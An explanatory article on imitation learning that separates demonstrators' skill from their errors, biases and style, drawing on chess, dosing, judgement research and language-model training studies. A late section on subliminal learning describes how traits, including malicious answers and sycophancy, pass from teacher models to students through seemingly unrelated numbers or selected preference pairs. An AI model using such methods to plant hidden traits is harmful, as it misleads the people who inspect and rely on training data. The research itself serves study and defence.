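# Separating expert skill from expert idiosyncrasy when imitating human demonstrations

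## Imitation training and the parts of an expert's behaviour

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from recorded examples of someone who can already do it. Each example is a demonstration, such as a chess move, a written answer or a robot's path down a corridor. The person who produced it is the demonstrator, or the annotator when the task is labelling or writing data. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace the simplest form of the method to late-1980s systems such as ALVINN, which turned visual input directly into driving commands.

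People use imitation because demonstrating a behaviour is often easier than specifying it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that it is simple to demonstrate how a robot should grasp a cup, but hard to write a reward function (a rule that scores how good each action is) that would lead the robot to grasp it well. However, the learner then receives no scores, only the demonstrator's actions, which reflect slips, habits and mistaken beliefs as well as competence. Separating skill from idiosyncrasy means keeping the competence and leaving out whatever is particular to the demonstrator and does not help the task.

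Language models are the largest current example. Companies pay people to write the answers a chatbot should give, then fine-tune a model on them, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a former freelance journalist's work on one such project, where several hundred workers made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. When a model imitates these answers, the situation is the question plus the words written so far, and the action is the next word.

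*Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robot can learn to move among people from an expert human driver. Each record pairs a situation with the driver's command. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on public records from Lichess, a free online chess server. They used ten months of records, which held about a billion games. The models received each game's moves and result as plain text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

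### The loss and its minimiser

Behaviour cloning is the standard way to do this. It trains the model to give high probability to the action the demonstrator took in each situation. With $N$ demonstrations, each a situation $s_i$ and an action $a_i$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The minus log of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero, so a policy incurs a large loss when it gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator did. Foster and colleagues note that the same sum is the basis of ordinary language-model training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the label behind each term as "one-hot", meaning that all the weight is on the action the expert took. A move that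 the player would repeat every time therefore enters the sum in the same way as a move that she regretted at once.

Take one chess position that comes up again and again. Suppose that 70 per cent of the players in the data castle, which is the good move, and 30 per cent push a pawn and lose a piece. A policy that castles with probability $p$ has an average loss in this position of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

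Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.7$. The best imitator therefore blunders 30 per cent of the time. A policy that castled 99 times in 100 would play much better chess but would be a much worse imitator, with an average loss of 1.39 (in natural logarithms) compared with 0.61 for the best imitator.

The same thing happens in general. Write $\bar f(a \mid s)$ for the share of demonstrations in situation $s$ that show action $a$. With unlimited data, the average loss in that situation splits into two terms:

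$$-\sum_a \bar f(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(\bar f)$ measures how unpredictable the demonstrators' behaviour is, and it does not depend on the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy is from $\bar f$. Maximising the log probability of the demonstrations is therefore the same problem as minimising this divergence. The robot-control paper *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) also states this equivalence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches $\bar f$, so the minimiser is $\bar f$, the demonstrators' mixture of behaviour. The formula does not include the reward function, so a common bad habit gets a high probability just as a common skilful action does.

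If $k$ demonstrators contribute equally, the mixture is the average of their policies, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic version in which each person's weight depends on how often they appear in the given situation. Someone who writes a great deal about tax law then strongly influences what the model writes about tax law, whether or not they understand the subject.

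Zhang and colleagues draw a consequence from the equal-weights case. The expected reward of the mixture is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. So a model that draws its actions with exactly the probabilities it has learned cannot outperform the best demonstrator. (The proof needs unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. With unequal weights the result can fail, for instance if the people who know most about a subject also write most about it.)

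More data does not help with this. Foster and colleagues prove that if a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's own policy, then after $n$ recorded trajectories behaviour cloning satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, here between the trajectories of the learned policy and those of the demonstrator. Ten times as many demonstrations make the bound ten times tighter. But the policy is closing in on the demonstrator, slips included. The theorem makes no assumption that the demonstrator is any good, and the authors measure the learner's shortfall against the reward that the demonstrator earned, not against the best reward possible.

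For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Han and colleagues give the usual alternative, which is to minimise the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. The policy that minimises this loss outputs the mean of the demonstrated actions and discards their spread. This sometimes improves the behaviour, but it can also be disastrous. If half the drivers pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, the mean is to drive straight ahead. This loss does not depend on the quality of the actions either.

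### Five things mixed in with skill

A demonstrator's behaviour on a given occasion can contain the following five parts, besides plain skill that anyone could identify from the record. The examples come from a doctor's prescribing.

| Part | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Variation in one person's decisions on the same case | A doctor prescribes 104 mg in the morning and 117 mg for an identical patient at the end of a night shift |
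| Personal bias | A stable tendency of one demonstrator that makes performance worse and that others do not share | One doctor rounds every dose up, and colleagues do not |
| Shared bias | A stable tendency that makes performance worse and that most demonstrators have in common | Most doctors learned from the same old dosing chart, which runs high |
| Harmless style | A regular choice among options that are equally good for the task | A doctor always prescribes two 50 mg tablets where one of 100 mg would do as well |
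| Hidden reason | Information the expert acts on but the learner cannot see | A doctor lowers the dose because the patient looks frail, and the record holds only age and weight |

Idiosyncrasy covers random error, personal bias and harmless style. Bias that experts share is not idiosyncratic, but an imitator would still do better without it. Behaviour with a hidden reason is skill that looks like habit, so a method that removes it makes the policy worse.

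The record alone often does not show which part of an expert's behaviour a pattern belongs to. Suppose a doctor gives patients over seventy about a tenth less of a drug than her colleagues do. If the lower dose works less well, this is a personal bias. If any dose in that range works equally well, it is harmless style. If she is responding to kidney results missing from the dataset, it is a hidden reason, and her colleagues may be the ones in error. Behaviour cloning treats all three cases the same way because the recorded data are identical.

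Random error looks easier to separate out, since a person who decides the same case in two ways is visibly inconsistent. Goldberg (1970) had already asked, in *Man Versus Model of Man*, whether one could separate a clinician's unreliability from their strategy.

### Bias, variance and a wrong dose

For decisions that are numbers, there is an exact way to divide up the error. Let $X$ be a decision, $t$ the best answer and $\mu$ the average of the decisions. Write $X - t$ as $(X-\mu) + (\mu - t)$, square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because $X-\mu$ averages to zero, and what remains is

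$$\mathbb{E}[(X-t)^2] = (\mu - t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that this equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it gives variance the same weight as squared bias.

Suppose the best dose of a drug for a certain kind of patient is 100 mg, and one doctor prescribes 110 mg on average, with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The doctor's mean squared error is $10^2 + 8^2 = 100 + 64 = 164$.

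If the same doctor decides the case 16 times independently, averaging the decisions cuts the variance from 64 to 4, for an error of 104. With more decisions the error approaches 100 but goes no lower, because this doctor's decisions scatter around 110. Reducing it further requires decisions from other doctors. If doctors as a group average 106, the average over many of them has an error of $6^2 = 36$. This is the shared bias, and adding more doctors of the same kind will not reduce it.

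So the doctor's bias of 10 consists of 6 that everyone shares and 4 that is personal. (The squares do not add up in the same way: $36 + 16$ is only 52, and the other 48 of the 100 comes from the two biases pointing in the same direction. A doctor whose personal bias was 6 in the other direction would be right on average, by luck.)

A model that imitates this doctor using the log loss, and samples its doses from the distribution it has learned, has the same error of 164 as the doctor. If it trains on squared error instead, it prescribes 110 mg every time, for an error of 100. Now suppose a model trains on the whole profession, where doctors' personal averages scatter around 106 mg with a standard deviation of 5, and each doctor's doses vary from one decision to the next with the same standard deviation of 8. The log-loss model then has an error of $36 + 25 + 64 = 125$, and the squared-error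 model has an error of 36. Under either loss, imitating the whole profession gives a lower error than imitating this one doctor. But both models still average 106 mg, and no quantity of prescribing records from these doctors would show that 100 mg was the right dose.

The arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, but Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) warn in *Precision in the Face of Noise* that clinicians who discuss a case together can spread an error instead of cancelling it. Squared error also suits doses better than chess moves or sentences, which have no midpoint. Mistakes in moves and sentences can still be scattered or shared, but one has to count the choices instead of averaging them.

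### The same parts in the psychology of judgement

Kahneman wrote a book on scatter in professional judgement in 2021 with Olivier Sibony, who teaches business strategy, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their word for unwanted variability is noise, and they divide it into kinds that overlap a good deal with the parts above. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, explain them with two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. If one judge is harsher on average, the difference is level noise. If a judge would give a different sentence on a day when she was tired or in a hurry, that is occasion noise. Pattern noise is what makes the two judges rank the ten cases differently, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on repeat offenders. Wahid and colleagues give the corresponding equation, in which occasion noise is a component of pattern noise:

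$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Occasion noise is another name for random error. The three authors use "bias" to mean an error that most people make in the same direction, which is shared bias. Personal bias is partly level noise and partly the stable part of pattern noise. The doctor's extra 4 mg in the dose example could be either, and telling which would require looking at the doses the doctor gives to other kinds of patient.

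The match is imperfect, though. Level noise shows only that people differ, and a person who differs from the rest may be right. Pattern noise fits even less clearly. Sibony and Sunstein say that it reflects individuals' values, preferences and tastes, and they consider it the largest source of noise in many cases.

Professionals judging the same case can differ widely. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Nesterak recounts another case from the book, in which executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to vary by about 10 per cent, but the actual figure was about 55 per cent. Investigators can get such figures from a noise audit, in which they give the same case to many interchangeable professionals and measure how much the answers vary. An advantage over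 measuring bias is that they don't need to know the correct answer.

An archive of demonstrations is less useful than an audit for measuring noise. In an audit, everyone reads the same description of the case, so nobody can act on a fact that the others lack. Two doctors in an archive may have given different doses because their patients differed in a way nobody recorded, and the difference in doses would then look just like noise.

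Safely removing each part therefore requires different extra information. To remove random error, we need several decisions by the same person on the same case, or on cases that are similar enough. To remove personal bias, we need decisions by other demonstrators on comparable cases, and some reason to trust the group over the individual. Shared bias can only be removed with information from outside the group, such as what happened to the patients. To remove harmless style, we need to know which options are equally good. A hidden reason should be kept, and telling it apart from a habit requires some access to what the expert knew at the time.

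## What models pick up from the people behind their data

People's habits can enter a language model at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of whose writers didn't know they were demonstrating anything. In instruction tuning, the model is fine-tuned on example requests and good answers to them. Both stages are behaviour cloning, so they move the model towards its demonstrators' mixture of behaviour. In preference training, raters compare answers the model wrote instead of writing their own, and training then makes the kind they prefer more probable.

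### Habits of individual annotators

Some early measurements come from datasets used to fine-tune and test a model on a single task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets whose annotators wrote the examples themselves. In MNLI, an annotator read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, annotators wrote multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from Google, once on the examples alone and once with the annotator's ID attached to each example.

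| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without IDs (%) | Accuracy with IDs (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | below 0.001 |

Adding the annotator's ID raised accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. The ID carries no information about science or common sense, so it can help only if annotators differ in how the right answer relates to the text. For example, if one annotator tends to make the correct option the longest, a model given that annotator's ID can favor the longest option.

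The model may not need the ID, because it can often recognise the annotator from the writing. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify each dataset's five most prolific annotators from their examples alone. They measured its performance with F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the annotators in CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. Its scores for the MNLI annotators were all below 0.5.

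A model that relies on such habits should do worse on questions from new people. For each dataset, the researchers held out all the examples of five small groups of annotators, one group at a time, and compared accuracy with a random held-out set of the same size. In OpenBookQA accuracy fell for every group, by between 12 and 23 points. In the other two datasets it fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points in CommonsenseQA and 5 in MNLI. (The CommonsenseQA figures are noisy, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points.)

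Accuracy might also drop on some annotators' questions because those questions are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out all the work of one prolific annotator, then moved 10, 20 or 30 per cent of it into the training set, dropping other examples at random to keep the set the same size. Adding these examples should make little difference if the questions are hard, but should raise accuracy sharply if the problem is that the training set lacked that annotator's work. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the prolific annotators. In MNLI it barely changed, so the drops there seem mostly to reflect difficulty. MNLI has over seventy times as many examples as OpenBookQA, and its annotators contributed more evenly, which probably makes any one person's habits matter less.

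The control shows that something about the annotator matters, but doesn't identify it. It could be phrasing, favourite topics or a way of inventing wrong answers. No one tested whether these habits made the questions worse, so they could be harmless style or personal bias.

BERT is tiny by current standards, but larger models also have trouble with new annotators. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers fine-tuned large language models to predict how individual people would rate a text. The fine-tuned models predicted new annotators' ratings better than untuned models did. Adding demographic details gave almost no further gain, although it had given a small, consistent one for annotators in the training data. What a model learns about one person's judgement therefore seems to carry over poorly to someone else of similar background. (Some methods make deliberate use of annotators' identities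 instead of treating them as a nuisance.)

### Style without ability

A model can copy a demonstrator's style without gaining the demonstrator's skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, so the demonstrator was a model rather than a person. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's, because the imitators had copied its confident manner and the raters took this for competence. However, on tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap in ability between the original open models and ChatGPT.

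Imitation does not always have this limit. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 outputs of its much larger reasoning model, most of them worked solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0 per cent for the same starting model trained with reinforcement learning instead. A demonstration that includes the reasoning gives a model more to copy than a finished answer does. But the starting model was also much stronger than those of 2023, so comparing this result with the earlier one doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

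When a model imitates a human author, the method affects how strongly readers' ratings of style and quality are correlated. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on an author's books with models given only instructions and examples in a prompt. Experts' ratings of writing quality and of faithfulness to the author's style had a correlation of 0.64 for the prompted texts but only 0.39 for the fine-tuned texts. According to the paper, clichés and other signs of machine writing lower both ratings in prompted text, and once fine-tuning removes them, experts can judge style and quality separately. The correlation for general readers fell much less, from 0.52 to 0.45.

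Prompting also falls short with ordinary people's writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models received a few samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write, but no further training. They struggled to reproduce the implicit style of the 150 email writers and 100 bloggers in the study.

### Copied mistakes

Models pick up people's errors as well as their style. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex wrote worse code after prompts with subtle bugs than after clean ones, and the gap was wider for larger models.

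This is what one would expect from a good imitator of a mixture of people. Suppose that 80 per cent of programmers make a mistake in 2 per cent of functions, and the other 20 per cent make one in 20 per cent of functions. With no other information, the best prediction for the next function is a 5.6 per cent chance of a bug. Now suppose that the prompt contains one buggy function. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a careless programmer wrote it is

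$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 0.71$$

and the predicted chance of a bug in the next function rises to about 15 per cent. So a model that could write the function correctly may still get it wrong, because a mistake is more likely from the sort of person who seems to be writing.

Later models also repeat particular bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to complete code at places in real Java projects where a programmer had once made a mistake. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44 per cent were identical to the original. The projects are public, so the models may have memorised some of these bugs rather than learned a general habit. Either way, the bugs probably come from the large archive of code used in pretraining, not from a curated set of demonstrations.

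### Cognitive biases

Annotators also share some biases with almost everyone else. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested language models for three of these in *Instructed to Bias*. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. People tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If both probabilities are four times as high, the $3,000 becomes certain and many people switch to it, although an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is still worth more on average. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is valid. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior third product changes which of the other two people choose.

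The researchers gave each model a neutral version of a problem and a version designed to trigger the bias. The score is the share of answers that match the bias on the triggering version, minus the share on the neutral one. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
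|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Pretraining | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Plus instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | Pretraining | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Plus instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretraining | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Plus instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Plus preference training | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

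These scores rose with tuning in every model family. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product and −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one. Some of the increase may come from a difference in measurement, because the researchers took the tuned models' answers from generated text but compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers for the pretrained models.

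One explanation for these biases is that instruction data contains human answers, with human reasoning errors. Another is that tuning brings out tendencies the model already had. To find out which, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, because randomness in training also affects the scores. If the instruction data causes the biases, they should be most similar in models that share a dataset, rather than in models that share a pretrained base, as expected if pretraining is the cause.

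Each model received a list of 32 bias scores, which served as its coordinates. The researchers then grouped the models by base or by dataset and measured how well each grouping fitted, using the silhouette score. For one model this is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. Grouping by base gave an average of 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

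So the biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. The effect is not large, since a perfect grouping would score 1. Instruction data also made some difference. In a finer comparison that kept a separate score for each scenario, grouping by dataset scored 0.034, which is above chance but below the 0.066 for grouping by base model. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show that the writers of that text were responsible.

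The 2023 and 2025 findings are compatible if tuning brings biases out and the base model largely determines which ones. In OLMo, the developers' own fine-tuning raised belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53. But it moved the certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13 and belief bias on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, away from the human pattern. Correcting the instruction demonstrations would therefore probably not be enough to remove such biases.

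### Words that raters like

Preference training may explain some of chatbots' odd vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no other obvious reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. The words were much rarer in several large collections of human text, including Wikipedia and news, so imitating ordinary writing does not seem to explain the overuse. They also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English the study checked.

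They then tested whether raters like these words. Participants in India chose between two versions of an abstract, one with several of the words and one without. The 607 relevant ratings showed a slight preference for the version without them, which could be chance ($p = 0.174$). Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. For the other abstracts, they slightly preferred the version with the words, but not significantly. The method also put the words at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had to work them into abstracts where they did not always fit.

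Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, continue almost 10,000 abstracts. Instruct, the only one that had gone through preference training, used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base. They then generated many versions of other abstracts and removed any that contained the notorious words from 2024. From the rest they built 30 pairs, each with two versions of similar length, one with many of the words that Instruct favours and one with few. Participants from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used preferred the version with many in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings.

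The paper reports this as highly significant ($p < 0.01$), but the evidence is weaker. The test treats the ratings as independent, although they came from only about 210 people. A regression in the same paper, which allows for repeated ratings by one person and of one pair, gives the same 52.4 per cent with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true figure could well be 50. The regression's z-value of 33.2 comes from comparing the preference with zero, not 50 per cent. Llama Instruct also went through instruction tuning, which could account for part of the change in vocabulary.

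If the preference is real, even one this small could matter, because ratings affect a model differently from demonstrations. A model that cloned these participants' own writing would use "nuanced" about as often as they do. Preference training instead pushes the model towards whatever scores higher. In the standard theory, its optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is the reward inferred from the ratings, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If raters prefer one kind of text 52.4 per cent of the time, the usual way of inferring rewards gives a difference of $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that kind of text becomes $e^{0.96} \approx 2.6$ times as probable relative to the other. So a model can end up overusing a word that its raters like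 slightly and hardly ever write.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on another's outputs, can also pass on traits through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a "teacher" model that researchers fine-tuned to like owls and then used to continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers gave the owl as its favourite animal. Numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers made students more likely to give such answers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

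In the original experiments the effect depended on the teacher and student being closely related, for instance as two fine-tuned versions of one base model. A short calculation shows why that helps. Let both start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and let fine-tuning move the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and step size $\eta$, its weights move by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta$. Then

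$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input was. If the teacher acquired its love of owls in one small gradient step, the student's step will also make it like owls more, or at least not less. With a different starting point, the student has a different $J$, and the inequality no longer follows.

A human demonstrator shares no weights with the model, so this argument gives no reason to expect subliminal learning from people. But it shows only that shared starting weights are sufficient, and weaker transfer may happen without them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that were related to them to varying degrees. They measured how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability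 than any comparison student did, and how large the increase was in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

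Transfer therefore still occurs when the teacher and student don't share a starting point, but it is usually far weaker. When Tang and colleagues instead trained students on the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities, related pairs had no consistent advantage. The number experiments are the closer comparison to learning from people, though, because people provide only the word or action they chose, not these probabilities.

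Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even between related models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

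Work on the mechanism suggests why it matters whether the teacher and student models are related. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to rare points in the data where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to the trait. Part of that direction is specific to the model, and it fits another model's outputs less well.

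A model can also pick up a rater's trait from ratings alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw only the scores. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, its preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and a typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, which suggests that a human rater would not have this effect either.

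People could still pass on hidden traits by a route that does not require shared weights. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. They ask how much a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait would increase a model's own preference for $y^+$:

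$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

The method uses this score to select pairs that favour the trait. No single pair has to show the trait, but the weak correlations add up, and training on the selected pairs gives the trait to models with quite different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that several student models became more sycophantic or more misaligned when trained on selections of this kind than when trained on random subsets of the same data.

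These experiments used a model's scores to select the data. A human rater also selects data by choosing the preferred answer in each pair. A rater with a slight but consistent taste for flattery could in principle produce the same kind of dataset without writing anything flattering, and a reader who checked the pairs one at a time might see nothing wrong with any of them.

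## Averaging out errors that differ between demonstrations

If demonstrators err in different directions, a model that pools their decisions can be more accurate than any of them, even if the training data doesn't mark which decisions were wrong. Psychologists found a version of this around 1970, using only linear regression. A chess model can outplay the people whose games it learned from for the same reason.

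### A formula for each psychologist

Goldberg noted that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction add random error, which can only make the judgements less accurate. A formula that captured how a clinician usually weighs the evidence, without the random error, might therefore be more accurate than the clinician.

The test used ratings that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected. The patients were 861 people from seven psychiatric hospitals and clinics, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis (an older name for conditions such as severe anxiety). Each had filled in the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at the scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear model,

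$$\hat Y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11}$$

where the $x$'s are a patient's scores, and regression chooses the $b$'s that bring $\hat Y$ as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The diagnoses played no part in the fitting. In the terms of imitation learning, this is behaviour cloning with squared error and a very simple policy.

Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the diagnoses, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models more accurate than the psychologists they copied. It also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

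The regression in effect treats patients with similar scores as near-repetitions of one case, so nobody has to rate the same patient twice. It fits only 12 numbers to 861 ratings, so a rating that was too high one day and another that was too low the next mostly cancel. But the regression also averages away any skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as knowing that two scores matter only in combination. Meehl picked this task because clinicians believed it depended on such combinations.

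### The lens model equation

An equation from earlier research on judgement shows how these two effects trade off. The research used psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which treats a person's judgement and the true outcome as two functions of the same cues. Here the cues are the 11 scores.

Rescale the judge's ratings $Y_s$ and the outcomes $Y_e$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then split each into the part that a linear function of the cues predicts and a remainder:

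$$Y_s = R_s L_s + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;U_s, \qquad Y_e = R_e L_e + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;U_e$$

The $L$'s are the linear predictions and the $U$'s are the remainders, all rescaled in the same way. The remainder of a regression is uncorrelated with every cue, so if we multiply the two equations together and take the average, the cross terms vanish. Write $G$ for the correlation between $L_s$ and $L_e$, and $C$ for the correlation between $U_s$ and $U_e$. The judge's accuracy is then

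$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model of the judge outputs only $L_s$, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. The table below gives Goldberg's totals. The last column is for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, treated as a single judge.

| Quantity | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Averaged psychologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | How closely the judge's weights match the best weights | 0.68 | 0.72 |
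| $R_e$ | How well the best linear model predicts the diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $R_s$ | How well a linear model predicts the judge's ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| $C$ | Accuracy of the judge's departures from the linear model | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| $G R_e$ | Accuracy of the model of the judge | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| $r_a$ | Accuracy of the judge | 0.28 | 0.35 |

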